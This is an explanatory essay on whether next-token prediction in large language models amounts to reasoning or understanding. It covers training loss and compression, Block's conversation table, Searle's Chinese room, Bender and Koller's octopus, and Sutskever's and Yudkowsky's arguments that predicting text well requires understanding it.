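# Next-token prediction as an account of reasoning and intelligence

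## What next-token prediction is and what is being disputed

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict how existing text continues, and they write their answers one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Computer scientists, philosophers and journalists disagree about whether such a system can reason, understand or be intelligent. In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper of The Atlantic wrote that these models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Some months later, The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* ridiculed that claim. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) collected slogans from both camps, such as "glorified autocomplete" and "superhuman reasoners",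 and criticized each for mistaking a real feature of these systems for the whole.

### From word counts to the transformer

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, tested how closely simple chance processes could imitate English. He began with 27 equally likely symbols, the letters and a space, and got strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Next he gave each letter its frequency in English, such as 12 percent for E and 2 percent for W. Then he made each letter depend on the one before it, and after that on the two before it, which produced near-words like "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE". He then switched to whole words, chosen first by frequency alone and finally by which word came before, and got "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". He made most of these samples without frequency tables, by opening a book at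 random, reading until he met the current letter or word, writing down whatever followed it, and turning to another page to repeat the process.

Shannon stopped there because "the labor involved becomes enormous at the next stage". Computers later took over that labor, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, and most valid sequences have never occurred anywhere. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) gives the example "tickled an echidna", for which Google found no match on the internet when he wrote. A table of counts gives that phrase a probability of zero, though any reader of English would accept it. The table can't use its counts for similar phrases, such as "tickled a hedgehog", to make a better estimate. Counting still worked well for machine translation over short ranges, and one collection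 from 2006 held the frequencies of more than a billion five-word sequences.

Current models get around this with the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which can be words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) shows a common tokenizer splitting "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers whose values it learns in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention step, which mixes information from earlier positions into the current one, and a small further network, which reworks the result. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both animals and sport, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last block, the network converts the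 vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Words with similar uses tend to get similar vectors, so what the model learns from text about hedgehogs can help it predict text about echidnas.

### The probability of a text and the training loss

The product rule of probability turns these single predictions into the probability of a whole text. Write t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for the tokens, and read the upright bar as "given":

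P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training pushes the probability of real text up. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to handle, so developers take the logarithm, reverse the sign and average over the tokens. The result is the loss:

L = −(1/n) × [ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "the", "cat" and "sleeps", and the training text is "the cat sleeps". After "the cat", a good model assigns a probability of 0.01 to "the", 0.10 to "cat" and 0.89 to "sleeps". A bad model assigns 0.89 to "the", 0.10 to "cat" and 0.01 to "sleeps". The sums below use invented figures for the earlier tokens.

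| Actual token | Good model: probability | Good model: loss | Bad model: probability | Bad model: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| cat | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| sleeps | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Whole text | 0.374 (product) | 0.33 (average) | 0.0002 (product) | 2.84 (average) |

A model that gave each token a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.10 throughout. The bad model's loss is higher because the logarithm penalizes a confident mistake much more than a uniform guess.

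No model can reduce the loss on ordinary text to zero, because writers have choices about what comes next. If "sleeps" follows "the cat" in 89 cases out of 100, "cat" in 10 and "the" in 1, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.38 at that position. This minimum is the entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. In 1948 Shannon estimated that the structure of English, over stretches of up to about eight letters, determines roughly half of what a person writes. His 1951 sequel, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, raised the figure to roughly 75 percent and noted that structure across paragraphs and chapters might raise it further. So a good deal of the predictability of English comes from longer-range structure, such as grammar, subject matter and the course of an argument, and a model has to use that structure somehow to keep lowering its loss.

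### What developers train besides prediction

In pre-training, developers start with random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), feed in real text, compute the loss at every position in parallel, and adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this many times. Williamson shows a small transformer trained on Shakespeare that continues "to be or not" with near-random letters after 200 steps and with passable mock-Shakespeare after 2,400. Commercial models differ mainly in scale. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) observes that the prediction task and the basic transformer design have stayed remarkably constant across the major models.

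Pre-training yields a base model, which Williamson compares to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, with output as likely to contain insults or lies as the pages it learned from. Few people use base models. Developers next post-train the model, first by having it imitate good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then rate the model's own answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Another form of reinforcement learning replaces human raters with tasks whose results can be checked, such as a sum or a program that must run. The model produces many attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely.

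In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, the software writer Garrin McGoldrick (2026) compares pre-training with reinforcement learning. Both adjust the model to make some token more probable given the tokens before it. In pre-training, a human author wrote that token, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generated it as part of a high-scoring response, which need not resemble anything in the training text. How much reinforcement learning adds to what the base model could already do is contested.

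Reinforcement learning of this kind also produced the reasoning models of the past two years, which write a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two main ways to get one. A user can ask for it (the classic prompt is "let's think step by step"), or developers can train the model to produce it. OpenAI says that its reasoning models learn through training to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize mistakes. Writing out the steps can help because each token becomes input for the ones after it, so the model can use intermediate results that it has already written. But the reasoning in those steps may not always explain the improvement. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, cites an experiment in which even semantically invalid chains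 improved performance on certain tasks.

### Three meanings of "it just predicts the next token"

"Next-token prediction" can describe how a model was trained, how it produces output, or what it computes between input and output. People on both sides of the dispute switch between these meanings without saying so.

"Next-token prediction" accurately describes the training objective of a base model, but it is incomplete for nearly every model the public uses. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its maker reworked it for children with colors and molds. WD-40 was meant to displace water, and many people use it as a lubricant, but the company never much redesigned it for that job, so on their view it is still a water displacer. They argue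 that language models resemble Play-Doh, since developers go on to optimize them for answering questions and giving advice. One can object that the later training changes the model only superficially and that it still works by prediction. The argument from function doesn't really answer this objection, because it shows only what the system is now for, and a system can be for giving advice without understanding any of it.

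The phrase accurately describes how mainstream models produce output, both before and after post-training. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives separate formal definitions of pre-training, in which the model predicts each token from the real text before it, and use, in which it works from the prompt and its own earlier output. The program may take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. We can infer very little from the one-at-a-time format, because the product rule can break any probability distribution over texts into next-token probabilities. A mathematician typing out a proof also produces one symbol after another, and a well-informed observer could put a probability on each. The format also doesn't limit a model to talk, because the tokens can spell out a command to another program, whose reply is then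 added to the input. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases in this way, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

The real disagreement is about what the network computes internally. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution. Selection for survival and reproduction shaped the human brain, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, a network shaped by prediction may do ordinary arithmetic in order to predict. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who infers the mechanism directly from the objective, but it shows only that such a mechanism is possible. The same objective might equally have produced a mass of shallow shortcuts.

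A test score may not show whether a system has captured the relation behind what it predicts. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite list of past observations. EQUATION computes ½ × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 percent right and EQUATION gets 76 percent, because the formula ignores air friction. LOOK-UP scores higher, but only EQUATION contains anything like the relation between time and distance.

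### Reasoning, understanding, coherence and intelligence

Chen and colleagues say that which of the two systems understands falling objects better depends on the account of understanding. LOOK-UP does better on ability-based accounts, which equate understanding with successful performance, while EQUATION does better on model-based accounts, which equate it with having the right internal structure. Some philosophers add further conditions, such as the right causal history or conscious experience. For language models, a workable definition is that to understand something is to have an internal model that tracks its real regularities and supports reliable prediction. This definition combines structure with performance and leaves consciousness aside. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) defends a version that also requires stable principles linking the internal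 model to its target. Freeborn thinks that current systems often meet this standard but fall short of scientific understanding.

Reasoning is drawing conclusions from available information, often over several steps. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) separates formal reasoning, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, from informal reasoning, which relies on intuition and everyday judgment. Researchers mostly assess both kinds by behavior, as *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges. Højer objects to this, arguing that the standard definitions describe a process of thinking logically and systematically, while his field has come to use the word for a format of output.

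Logical coherence is a narrower property, meaning that a system's statements are consistent with one another and its conclusions follow from their premises. Højer proposes measuring it with two quantities, ε and δ. Given two logically equivalent prompts that are worded differently, a coherent model should assign nearly the same probabilities to what comes next, and ε is the distance between the two distributions. When a conclusion follows from a premise by a rule of logic, the model should give that conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ, with δ close to zero. The training loss does not directly require ε or δ to be small.

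Intelligence is the broadest of the four. It is the ability to solve problems across many settings, including unfamiliar ones. Højer counts reasoning as a key criterion for it. Coherence alone seems insufficient for intelligence, since a pocket calculator is coherent about sums but can't solve other kinds of problems.

### The main positions

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that prediction excludes reasoning. In their view, models generate text from learned associations, and the result looks like reasoning because the human texts the models learned from contain reasoning. Williamson takes the opposite position, that prediction at its best requires understanding. A third view, close to that of Keller and Eisenmann, is that a simple objective does not by itself determine whether a model reasons, because that depends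 on the mechanism that training happened to produce.

Højer supports the first position by observing that a model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context is a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state. He concludes that the model's apparent logic reflects regularities in the data. The observation is correct, but it doesn't establish that conclusion on its own. The "state" here is the entire text in the model's context, and a program that multiplied numbers flawlessly by the schoolbook method, within a fixed length, would also be a Markov chain. Williamson's position has a different gap. It concerns a system that is very good at prediction, so we still have to find out how good a particular model is, and on what material. The third view avoids both problems but gives no general answer, because the mechanism may differ between models and between tasks within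 the same model.

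## The lookup table, the Chinese room and the octopus

The idea that a system could give good answers without understanding is older than language models. Philosophers and linguists have explored it with thought experiments, and three come up constantly in this dispute: a machine that reads its replies off a stored table, a man who follows rules for Chinese symbols, and an octopus that taps a telegraph cable. People often cite them together, but they rely on different senses of "understanding", and an answer to one may not answer the others.

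### Block's table of conversations

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Some philosophers and AI researchers turned the test into a definition of intelligence. In the most careful version of that definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would have this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

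Suppose that programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. The list is finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many in an hour. The programmers keep the conversations in which one party's lines are all sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with the three lines so far, and so on. The machine would always have a sensible reply, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because anything clever it says, such as a pun, was thought of by the programmers.

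Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He did not require the process to be human, and thought it would be chauvinist to call Martians stupid because their minds worked differently from ours. His machine lacks "richness" of information processing, which he suspected had to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, though he admitted that he could not say much more than that. His argument does not involve consciousness. It also does not depend on clever people having written the replies, since Block held that an identical table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent.

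One objection is that nobody could build the lookup table. Block put the number of conversations at 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that he was refuting a definition, which takes only one logically possible counterexample. This seems right, but it also means the argument gives us no reason to think any actual machine works this way.

### The size of the table for a language model

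Like Block's machine, a language model pairs every possible input with an output, in this case a probability for each next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens, a table of these outputs would need one entry for each possible context:

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1,000 × log₁₀ 50,000) ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

Contexts shorter than 1,000 tokens add only about 0.002 percent to the total number of entries. Most entries are for gibberish, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, the table would still need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and the largest training sets contain tens of trillions of tokens, a little over 10¹³. So a model cannot store the table and must compute its answers, and nearly all the long contexts it processes in use were absent from its training data.

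The calculation rules out a complete lookup table, but the computation a model uses instead need not be intelligent. Shannon's method of choosing each word by the one before it needs only 2.5 billion entries, yet it gives a prediction for every one of the 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ contexts because it ignores everything but the last word. ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such as "father" and building a stock reply around them. Block suggested that a modest set of stored conversations plus tricks like these might do as well in a Turing test as most people would. A model without a complete table could also still have memorized particular passages and the answers to popular questions. To learn what a model has instead of a table, we have to look at its behavior on new problems or at its internal activity, where researchers have found some representations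 of concepts.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed to save the definition by also requiring the system to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Language models satisfy this condition, since the work per token grows only modestly as the context gets longer. Block replied that adding this condition concedes his main point, because it concerns how the system works inside. He also doubted that the condition was enough. He imagined a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. This need not involve any explosion of search, but in his opinion the computer would be computing trajectories rather than thinking. This example is less convincing than the lookup table, because such a detailed simulation would contain a counterpart of every step in your reasoning. Block conceded that he had not fully argued the case.

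### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) criticized programs from Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program of this kind could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, though the story doesn't say so. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands such stories.

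John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the writing they send in "a story" and "questions", and the symbols he hands out "answers". With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

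Searle's premises are that a computer program consists entirely of rules for manipulating symbols by their form, and that a person could follow any such rules without learning what the symbols mean. He concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as one, and he left open whether some other material could have the same causal powers.

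Searle argued that the symbol manipulation in the room lacks intentionality, the property of being about something. When he reads "hamburger" in English, he knows that it refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese symbols refer to nothing as far as he can tell. Consciousness plays little part in the 1980 argument, though many readers take it to be the subject, with some reason, because Searle's test is to put yourself in the computer's place and ask whether you would understand. "Conscious grasp" is a fair name for what the man in the room lacks only if one thinks that grasping a meaning has to be conscious.

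Unlike Block's table, the room applies directly to language models, since a person could in principle do all of a model's arithmetic by hand. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. With one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and one operation per second, the person would need about 11,000 years for each token. The time required doesn't affect Searle's argument in principle, but it makes the thought experiment harder to trust. We are confident that there is no understanding in the room because we picture a man with a rule book, and no one can picture a process of that size.

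The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do the calculations in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also thought it absurd that a man and some bits of paper might together understand Chinese when the man alone doesn't. He warned that, by the same reasoning, his stomach would have understanding, since it can also be described as processing information.

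Searle's reply, in which the man memorizes the rules, assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing going on inside him does either. The same kind of assumption doesn't always hold for programs, since a computer can simulate a second computer that opens files the host cannot read. So Searle has not shown that the system lacks understanding. The systems reply doesn't show that the system understands, either, and Searle was right to complain that some of its defenders assume so because the answers are good.

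Block disagreed with Searle here, although people often list their examples together. He thought some systems consisting of a person shuffling symbols would be intelligent, provided the causal relations among their internal states mirrored those among ours. On Block's view, we have to know how a language model works before we can say whether it is intelligent. Searle would rule out in advance that anything could understand merely by running a program.

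### The octopus and symbol grounding

Forty years later, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a narrower claim, about what a system can learn from text. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) By form they mean any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to get across), and M contains each pair (e, i) in which someone can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A listener does this partly by using conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across its uses.

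In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will respond to A. Then O cuts the cable and poses as B. O can manage small talk, which has a mostly social function and only needs to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, O can only repeat something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O can't help because it has no idea what the words refer to.

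Bender and Koller conclude that a system which learns only from form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning, because they define meaning as the relation between form and communicative intent, and the training data has no information about intent. More text would only add more form. They connect this to the symbol grounding problem, set out by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in 1990, which asks how symbols get connected to the things they stand for. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

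Searle stipulates that the man in the room gives perfect answers, so no test of behavior could count against his argument. But Bender and Koller predict that the octopus, like any system without grounding, will eventually respond in a way that reveals its lack of understanding, so their argument can be tested.

### The bear and the sum, then and now

Bender and Koller tried their own examples on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They typed in a plea for help from someone who was being chased by a bear and had only sticks, and the output was "You're not going to get away with this!" They then tried a longer prompt in which a survivalist begins to give advice, and published the first five continuations. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another was the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt", followed by a news report about the bear's veterinary care. They also used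 the prompt "Three plus five equals". The continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and one had no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

The arithmetic prediction failed almost immediately. GPT-3, which also learned only by predicting text, could do three-digit arithmetic in 2020 when its prompt included a few worked examples. Everyday reasoning improved more gradually. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) reran 80 examples from 2020 on a newer version of the model and found far fewer "risibly bizarre" answers, though subtler errors remained. Prediction alone may not explain that improvement, because OpenAI had by then begun tuning its models on data from human labelers. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) quotes the company's account of a team of about 40 contractors and its admission that GPT-3 had no grounding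 in video or physical interaction.

Current chatbots get the sum right and give usable advice about the bear. Machines now also commonly pass for human, as the octopus did. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that they did so with human judges who, unlike A, knew that they might be talking to a machine. Passing still depends heavily on the judge. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the philosopher William Rapaport borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, and thinks that an expert who probes for missing abilities can still tell a machine from a human.

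These results are qualified evidence against the prediction that a text-trained system will fail at practical questions. The octopus learned only from two islanders' conversations, whereas a language model was trained on survival manuals and probably on Bender and Koller's paper too. Its good advice about bears might therefore come more from other people's advice than from any reasoning about sticks. Current models have also had a great deal of training that the octopus never had.

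### Stochastic parrots

Turing wrote in 1950 that an oral examination can reveal whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In 2021 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They argued that such a model stitches together sequences of words according to how they combined in its training data, without reference to meaning. They mainly warned about the costs and dangers of ever larger models. One danger is that readers supply the meaning themselves and then credit the machine with it, as A does with O.

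The phrase has since come to stand for the stronger claim that models can only match superficial patterns. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested this with descriptions of invented languages. They gave each model rules that combined rare or unattested features, so following the usual patterns of English would often produce a wrong answer, and they included no sample outputs to imitate. They ran each rule 50 times on each of five model setups, including a base model. The models differed a lot and many answers were poor, but for every rule at least one model showed clear evidence of following it. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The base model's answers also shifted in the right direction, but less than the other models' answers did.

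This is good evidence against the stronger claim, since word-by-word habits would tend to produce the wrong output. It is less relevant to the 2021 claim. Zimmerman and colleagues use "meaning" for the content of an instruction, which a model can take from one text and apply in producing another. They don't test whether the model connects any word to a thing in the world, and they explicitly say they are not claiming that it understands as people do.

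### Grounding through words, images and action

Some critics of the octopus argument hold that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Rope, for example, can be tied, can fray, and holds more weight than string. For number words, such relations may be nearly all there is to know, which would explain why arithmetic was the first of Bender and Koller's examples that language models could handle. Bender and Koller reply that similarity among words is only "a weak reflection of actual meaning". They also discuss translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no examples of translation between them. If such programs became as good as ordinary ones, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

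Relations among words seem to leave something out. People in a perfect mirror image of our world could write nearly all the same sentences about left and right, so text alone can hardly settle which side "left" refers to. But this gap is narrow, and it wouldn't prevent anyone from giving good advice about rope.

Ordinary text may also contain some grounding. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on Java programs, without seeing them run, could not learn what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that public Java code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted this, but said that a human developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret the tests. This requirement is doubtful, because the loss already rewards a model for correctly predicting the value in a test, and working out what the program does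 is one way to predict it.

The simplest reply to the octopus argument is to train on more than text. Bender and Koller agree that a system could learn meaning to the extent that its data represents what speakers are talking about, as captioned photographs do. They also exempt systems trained on tasks beyond predicting text. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues note that "LLM" now often covers models that process images and tool commands as well as language, and they describe agents that act, observe the result and adjust. On its own terms, the octopus argument therefore no longer covers most leading models, though it still applies to a base model trained only on text.

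Searle had already rejected a version of this reply. He imagined the room inside a robot, with some of the incoming symbols sent by a camera and some of the outgoing ones moving the robot's arms. The man inside still sees only shapes and doesn't know that he is operating a robot, so for Searle the camera adds input but not understanding. Bender and Koller ask only whether the data links words to things, so a camera can meet their objection without meeting Searle's.

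### Understanding without consciousness

The writer Andy Masley (2026) argues in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* that we can separate thinking from conscious experience. He uses a distinction drawn by Block, who invented the conversation table. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be someone. Access consciousness is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once, which an outside observer could describe completely. Masley claims that thinking and understanding mostly depend on neither. Where they do depend on consciousness, he says, it is access consciousness, and current models can reproduce the relevant aspects of it. He does not claim that models have experiences.

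Masley compares "think" with words we have already extended to machines. A forklift lifts things, although only animals used to do that, and "computer" was once a job title. He thinks people resist extending "think" in the same way because they picture the mind as a single package, held together by an inner observer who watches everything in it. He also thinks the choice of word matters because people who deny that AI can think often go on to predict that it can't plan or discover anything new.

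A follower of Searle would probably answer that lifting is a poor comparison. Anything that makes a crate go up has lifted it, but producing an answer in Chinese doesn't show whether the answer comes from understanding. Searle regarded talk of an automatic door "knowing" when to open as a metaphor that reflects our own purposes. His objection still applies if we set phenomenal consciousness aside, because the man in the room doesn't know what the symbols are about. On this view, making the symbols available to more parts of the system would only move them around without supplying that knowledge.

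Masley's argument is stronger if understanding just means having a reliable internal model, which researchers can test for without answering questions about experience. No test of ability can show whether a model has understanding in Searle's sense, because the man in the room would pass every such test. But then lacking that kind of understanding is no reason to predict that a model will fail at planning or discovery.

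## The argument that predicting text well requires understanding it

Block, Searle, and Bender and Koller imagined systems that give good answers and argued that such systems understand nothing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, took the opposing view in March 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction might never surpass human performance. Sutskever replied that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He said that the statistics of text come from people who have thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a network has to understand what creates those statistics in order to compress them. He thought that a good enough network could even guess what someone with far greater mental ability than anyone in its data would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent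 degree".

In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Training rewards any change to the network that makes the actual next token more probable.
2. The next token often depends on facts about the world, the writer's aims or the logic of the subject, as well as on the nearby words.
3. Once a model has used up the patterns in the nearby words, it can lower its loss further only by capturing those facts, aims and logic.
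4. A system that captures them well enough to predict reliably understands them, in the sense of having an internal model that tracks real regularities.
5. Large language models predict text very well.
6. So they understand at least some of what they read.

Step 1 describes how pre-training works, and step 4 is a definition that Searle would reject. The examples people give mostly support steps 2 and 3. Step 5 is harder to defend, because a model might predict text "very well" but still not well enough to require understanding.

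### Texts that are harder to predict than to write

Williamson compares two passages that each have a token missing. The first is the opening of a 1909 algebra book, which introduces a monkey called Genius. Readers can make reasonable guesses about what comes next, but they know too little about the monkey to be sure. The second is a proof from Robin Hartshorne's graduate textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. A mathematician can see that the missing token is almost certainly a symbol for a point, but the paragraph doesn't settle which point. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly 100 percent sure. Williamson concludes that a single prediction can require any amount of understanding, and that a system which predicts very well must have some. But Hartshorne's book is famous, so a model might just remember the symbol. A proof the model had never seen would be a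 better test.

Sutskever's example, from 2019, is a murder mystery that reveals the criminal's name near the end. A model that can predict the name must have worked out who did it from the evidence. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mystery's author need not have made this inference, since they may have picked the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards.

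Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, generalized this asymmetry in 2023, arguing that a predictor may have to be more intelligent than the writer it predicts. Scientists write down the result of an experiment after seeing it, whereas a predictor has to forecast it. An author may spend days on a page that a model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Predicting a writer's mistake is also harder than making it, because it requires knowing the writer well enough to expect that particular mistake.

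Finzi and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn to infer missing information from its effects. They generated random strings of 32 bits and updated each string four times with a fixed rule that set each bit according to its own value and those of its two neighbors. They then deleted the first few bits of the original string and trained a language model to predict the result from the remaining bits. The program that made the data only had to apply the rule and delete some bits, but the model had to work out which values of the missing bits fitted the part of the result it had already seen. It learned to do this as well as possible, apparently by testing all the possible values, but the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of deleted bits.

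A second experiment used an easier puzzle. The data came from random Markov chains on eight symbols, and the model saw only part of the table of transition probabilities. It first learned to use the probabilities it was given, and later to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The program that generated the data never estimated anything, so prediction can teach a network a skill that played no part in producing the text. In both experiments, though, every example posed the same puzzle, whereas ordinary text rarely repeats a puzzle so consistently.

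### Prediction and compression

Sutskever's remark about compressing statistics reflects an exact mathematical relation. A technique called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. The sender and the receiver run the same model, so before each token they both have the same list of probabilities. The sender transmits only enough bits to pick out the actual token, which takes about −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p. Expected tokens therefore cost almost nothing. With L for the loss, as before, the whole text takes

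−log₂ P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = n × L / ln 2 bits

With the probabilities used earlier, the good model needs 1.4 bits to encode "the cat sleeps" and the bad model needs 12.3. Lowering the loss is the same as compressing the text better.

The receiver also needs a copy of the model, so a fair count includes its size:

total length = length of the model + length of the text, given the model

This sum helps explain why Block's table of conversations doesn't refute the argument. A complete table could predict perfectly, and if Block is right it would understand nothing, but it would be far longer than the text it was meant to compress. To make the total short, a model has to replace many separate facts with something smaller that generates them, as ½ × g × t² replaces a list of observed falls. Step 3 therefore needs the extra assumption that the model is too small to store all the answers. Real models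 meet this condition for text as a whole. However, a rule such as "u usually follows q" also compresses English but requires very little understanding.

Finzi and colleagues apply a similar sum to learners with limited computing power. They call the information in the best model such a learner can find "epiplexity", and treat what the learner still can't predict as random. By this measure, small models learned more structure from a text collection than from chess games, and more from chess games than from images. Over 99 percent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact values of pixels. Even for text, the learnable structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

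### The product of two primes

Yudkowsky imagined a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Someone can easily write such a list by choosing primes and multiplying them, but predicting the primes that follow each product requires factoring it.

Suppose the primes have ten digits. There are about 404 million such primes, and a predictor that can't factor can do little better than spread its probability over them. For the smaller factor it pays

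log₂ 404,000,000 ≈ 28.6 bits

or about 29. (It could save a couple of bits by noticing that the smaller factor can't exceed the square root of the product.) A predictor that can factor pays almost nothing. The larger factor then follows by division.

The order of the text affects how hard it is to predict. If the list gave the primes first, the predictor would only have to multiply them. In Shannon's theory the total information is the same in either order, but the theory assumes unlimited computing power. An ordinary computer can factor a twenty-digit number in a fraction of a second, but a language model that has to print the factor immediately has only its fixed stack of layers for each token. When the primes have several hundred digits, factoring is so hard that much of the internet's encryption relies on that difficulty.

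So far this supports Yudkowsky, because the loss does reward a model for factoring. But the reward may be minute. If a factor of this kind occurs once in a billion tokens, learning to factor lowers the average loss by

29 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000003 bits per token

or about 3 hundred-millionths of a bit. If one token in 25 is "the", a model would gain as much by raising the probability it gives "the", wherever that word comes next, by half a millionth of its value. Training also works in small steps, each based on a batch of text, and most batches would contain no such list. A network with a third of a factoring method would probably predict the list no better than a network with none, so nothing would reward the early steps. Training may therefore never find the method.

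An ideal compressor would learn to factor even though a trained network might not. Ten trillion tokens would contain 10,000 of these factors, and computing them instead of storing them would save 290,000 bits, or about 36 kilobytes. A program that factors twenty-digit numbers fits in less than one kilobyte, so the shortest description of the data would include it.

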